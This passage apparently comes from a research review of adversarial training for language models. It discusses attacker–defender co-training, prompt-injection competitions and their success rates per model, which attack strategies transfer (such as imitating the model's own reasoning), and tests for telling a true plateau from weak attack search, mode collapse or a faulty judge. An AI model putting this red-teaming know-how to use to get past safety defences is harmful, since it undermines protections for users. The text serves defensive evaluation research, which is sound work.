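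Variety had first increased in two of the runs, reaching 141% of its starting level after one update in one run and 166% after two updates in the other. A developer who had stopped there would have concluded that reinforcement learning makes attacks more diverse. Tava decided when to stop after seeing some of the results, so the exact confidence intervals deserve caution, but the three runs ended very close together.

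### What more computing buys

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, directly measured how much compute attacks take. They trained classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, then hardened them against GCG, an attack that searches for token strings that need not be readable. In each round, they added 200 new attacks to a pool and trained the classifier on a sample from that pool and from clean examples. The models were Pythia and Qwen2.5, from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates describe older models.

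On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success from over 90% to under 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size tested. Those figures assume a fixed amount of search by the attacker, so the decline doesn't show that attacks are running out. When the attacker searched for longer, its success rate rose smoothly, even against adversarially trained models.

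For the spam task, Howe and colleagues worked out how much attack computing, $C_A$, would keep the success rate at 2% as the developer spent more on adversarial training, $C_D$. For each model size, the relationship was roughly

$$C_A\propto C_D^{\,s},\qquad s<1 .$$

With an illustrative $s$ of 0.5, doubling the resources used for defensive training would force the attacker to use only 41% more to keep succeeding. The defender did better with larger models, and if that trend continued, attacking could eventually take more resources than defending.

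A plateau on one kind of attack is also weak evidence of a plateau on similar kinds. The classifiers had trained on attacks placed at the end of the text. Larger models kept most of their resistance when attacks were placed slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted attacks placed at the beginning.

### What people find in competitions

Competitions show how many attempts people need to find an attack. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 participants in the contest described by *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times, or once in 29 attempts. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or once in 31. The similar success rates may be a coincidence, because the two contests had different tasks and the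 later one usually required participants to hide the attack from the user. Success rates also varied widely between models. In the later contest, a success took about 12 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 200 against Claude Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues plotted the running total of successes against the number of attempts. The total rose in nearly a straight line for every model, so the average number of attempts per success stayed about the same throughout the contest.

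This doesn't mean participants kept discovering new weaknesses, because the models didn't learn during the contest and a method that worked could keep working. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, and a second wave of scenarios gave participants new places to use old methods. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. For some models, the curve steepened sharply when somebody found a template like this.

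If each success belongs to type $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of types after $n$ independent successes is

$$\sum_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^n\big].$$

If there are finitely many types of attack, the number of types found levels off even as the number of successes keeps rising. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be a new type is the number of types seen exactly once divided by $n$, the number of successes so far. If 1,000 successes included 20 types that had appeared only once, the next success would have about a 1 in 50 chance of being a new type. The estimate depends on how finely attacks are divided into types.

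Some of the best attacks have been rediscoveries. Imitating the model's own reasoning was already a common strategy in the spring 2025 contest. It had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies in the later contest, and GPT-Red also found it during training.

In the contests, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, but none of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. An attacker can therefore appear to be improving against unseen models simply because those models are weak.

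Organisers have continued the series with new scenarios and newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Attacks from the 2026 contests broke GPT-5.6, which had resisted every attack from 2025. However, the scores don't distinguish new types of attack from old types adapted to new tasks.

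### Four explanations of a plateau

Suppose an attacker's success rate has stopped at 5%. The two models may be close to equilibrium, but the same curve could have three other causes:

| Explanation | What has happened | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | Neither player has a much better strategy | Freeze each player in turn and train several new opponents, including larger ones and different methods | None does much better |
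| Weak attacker search | Better attacks exist, but the attacker can't reach them | Allow more attempts or use a larger attacker | Success rises with the budget or the size |
| Mode collapse | The attacker has stopped trying attacks that it could write | Restart an attacker of the same size, or require different tactics, without a larger budget | Success rises without extra search |
| Saturated judge | The judge gives nearly the same score to answers that differ in harm | Rescore stored conversations with a new judge, and have people check a sample | The new scores separate answers that the old judge scored alike |

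The judge should be checked first, because the other tests rely on its verdicts and rescoring existing answers needs no new attacks. A bad judge can also make the number of successful attacks seem to grow. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries at a request has a 63% chance of at least one false success, even if every answer is safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that such errors especially favor attacks that sample many answers, and that evaluations are more reliable when they collect several flagged answers for each request.

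Training records can show one kind of saturation. GRPO compares attempts at the same request, so a group whose scores are all equal provides no training signal. In Tava's runs, the share of groups with unequal scores rose from 39% to 89%, so the attacker had more training signal at the end than at the beginning. A low share would be inconclusive, because even a good judge gives equal scores when every attack fails.

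Restarting the attacker helps distinguish mode collapse from weak search. If a new copy with the same budget finds attacks that the original missed, the original had probably collapsed. If the copy also fails but a larger attacker succeeds, the original was probably too weak. Both problems can occur together, and a copy may collapse onto the same tactic, so developers would need several restarts.

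Near-equilibrium is the remaining explanation once the others are ruled out. Even then, the evidence covers only the attackers tried. In the earlier example with a missing attack, every test using the same faulty oracle would have indicated equilibrium when it was actually 35 points away.

### The tests applied to published runs

Part of AdvGRPO's result holds up under judges that were not used in training. GPT-4.1 supplied the training rewards, but the final tests used each benchmark's own classifier, and attack success still fell sharply. The defender had therefore not merely learned to score well with GPT-4.1.

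The choice of judge matters more in Lifelong Safety Alignment. Wang and colleagues tested the original defender with an outside method called Simple Adaptive Attack. A language-model judge classified most of these attacks as failures, but a rule-based judge disagreed, and the reported success rate was 100%. After one round, the rate was still 96%, while the system's own attacker succeeded only 4% of the time. After two rounds, the outside method's rate fell to 38%. Either the defender had a large weakness that the system's own attacker couldn't find, or the rule-based judge was counting harmless answers as successful attacks. Human labels for the disputed answers would settle which explanation is right.

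There is good evidence that weak attackers can make a defender look strong. Wang and colleagues also tried an ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the attacker. After one round of training, it broke the original defender on only 8% of requests. A reasoning model of the same size reached 52%, and its 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions reached 78% and 73%, so the 8% reflected the attacker's weakness. Wallace and colleagues saw something similar on ten data-theft tasks, where GPT-5.5 stalled on the hard ones while GPT-Red kept making progress.

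Training with a larger attacker cut the AdvGRPO defender's failure rate from 8.1% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak, so the defender trained with the 7B attacker still had room to improve. On DAN, the difference was only 1.7 points. A stronger attacker that writes the same kind of attack would produce this pattern, so mode collapse is the better explanation for the remaining weakness on DAN. This evidence is not conclusive, because each setting had a single main run and a larger attacker might be no better at finding DAN-style attacks. A lower failure rate on DAN was possible, since AdvGame reached 10.3% with the same original defender.

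*CHASE* offers some support for the importance of variety. In it, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker without jailbreak templates, then used the attacks it found to train Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. Across five unfamiliar kinds of attack, the average harm score fell by 43.2%. They report that an otherwise identical defender trained on one fixed kind of attack did not generalise in this way. But the score for PAIR, which rewrites its prompts in response to refusals, fell by only 20% to 28%, and hand-written role-play templates still succeeded 27.8% of the time. The experiment covered a single cycle of attack and defence, so it can't show whether more cycles would close these gaps.

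No published run passes the test for near-equilibrium. In *MAGIC*, the attacker stopped improving while an outside search for attacks still succeeded more than a third of the time. Ma and colleagues reported falling exploitability, but they computed it using only models already in their pools. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they tested.

The most useful missing test for AdvGRPO would be to freeze the final defender and train several new attackers against it from the original weights, some with the old instructions and some with different strategies. This would take fairly little compute, since training an attacker alone took 200 steps, compared with up to 500 for co-training. If only the attackers with different strategies succeeded, the plateau would have come from the narrow range of attacks. If all of them failed, the next step would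 be to try a larger attacker.
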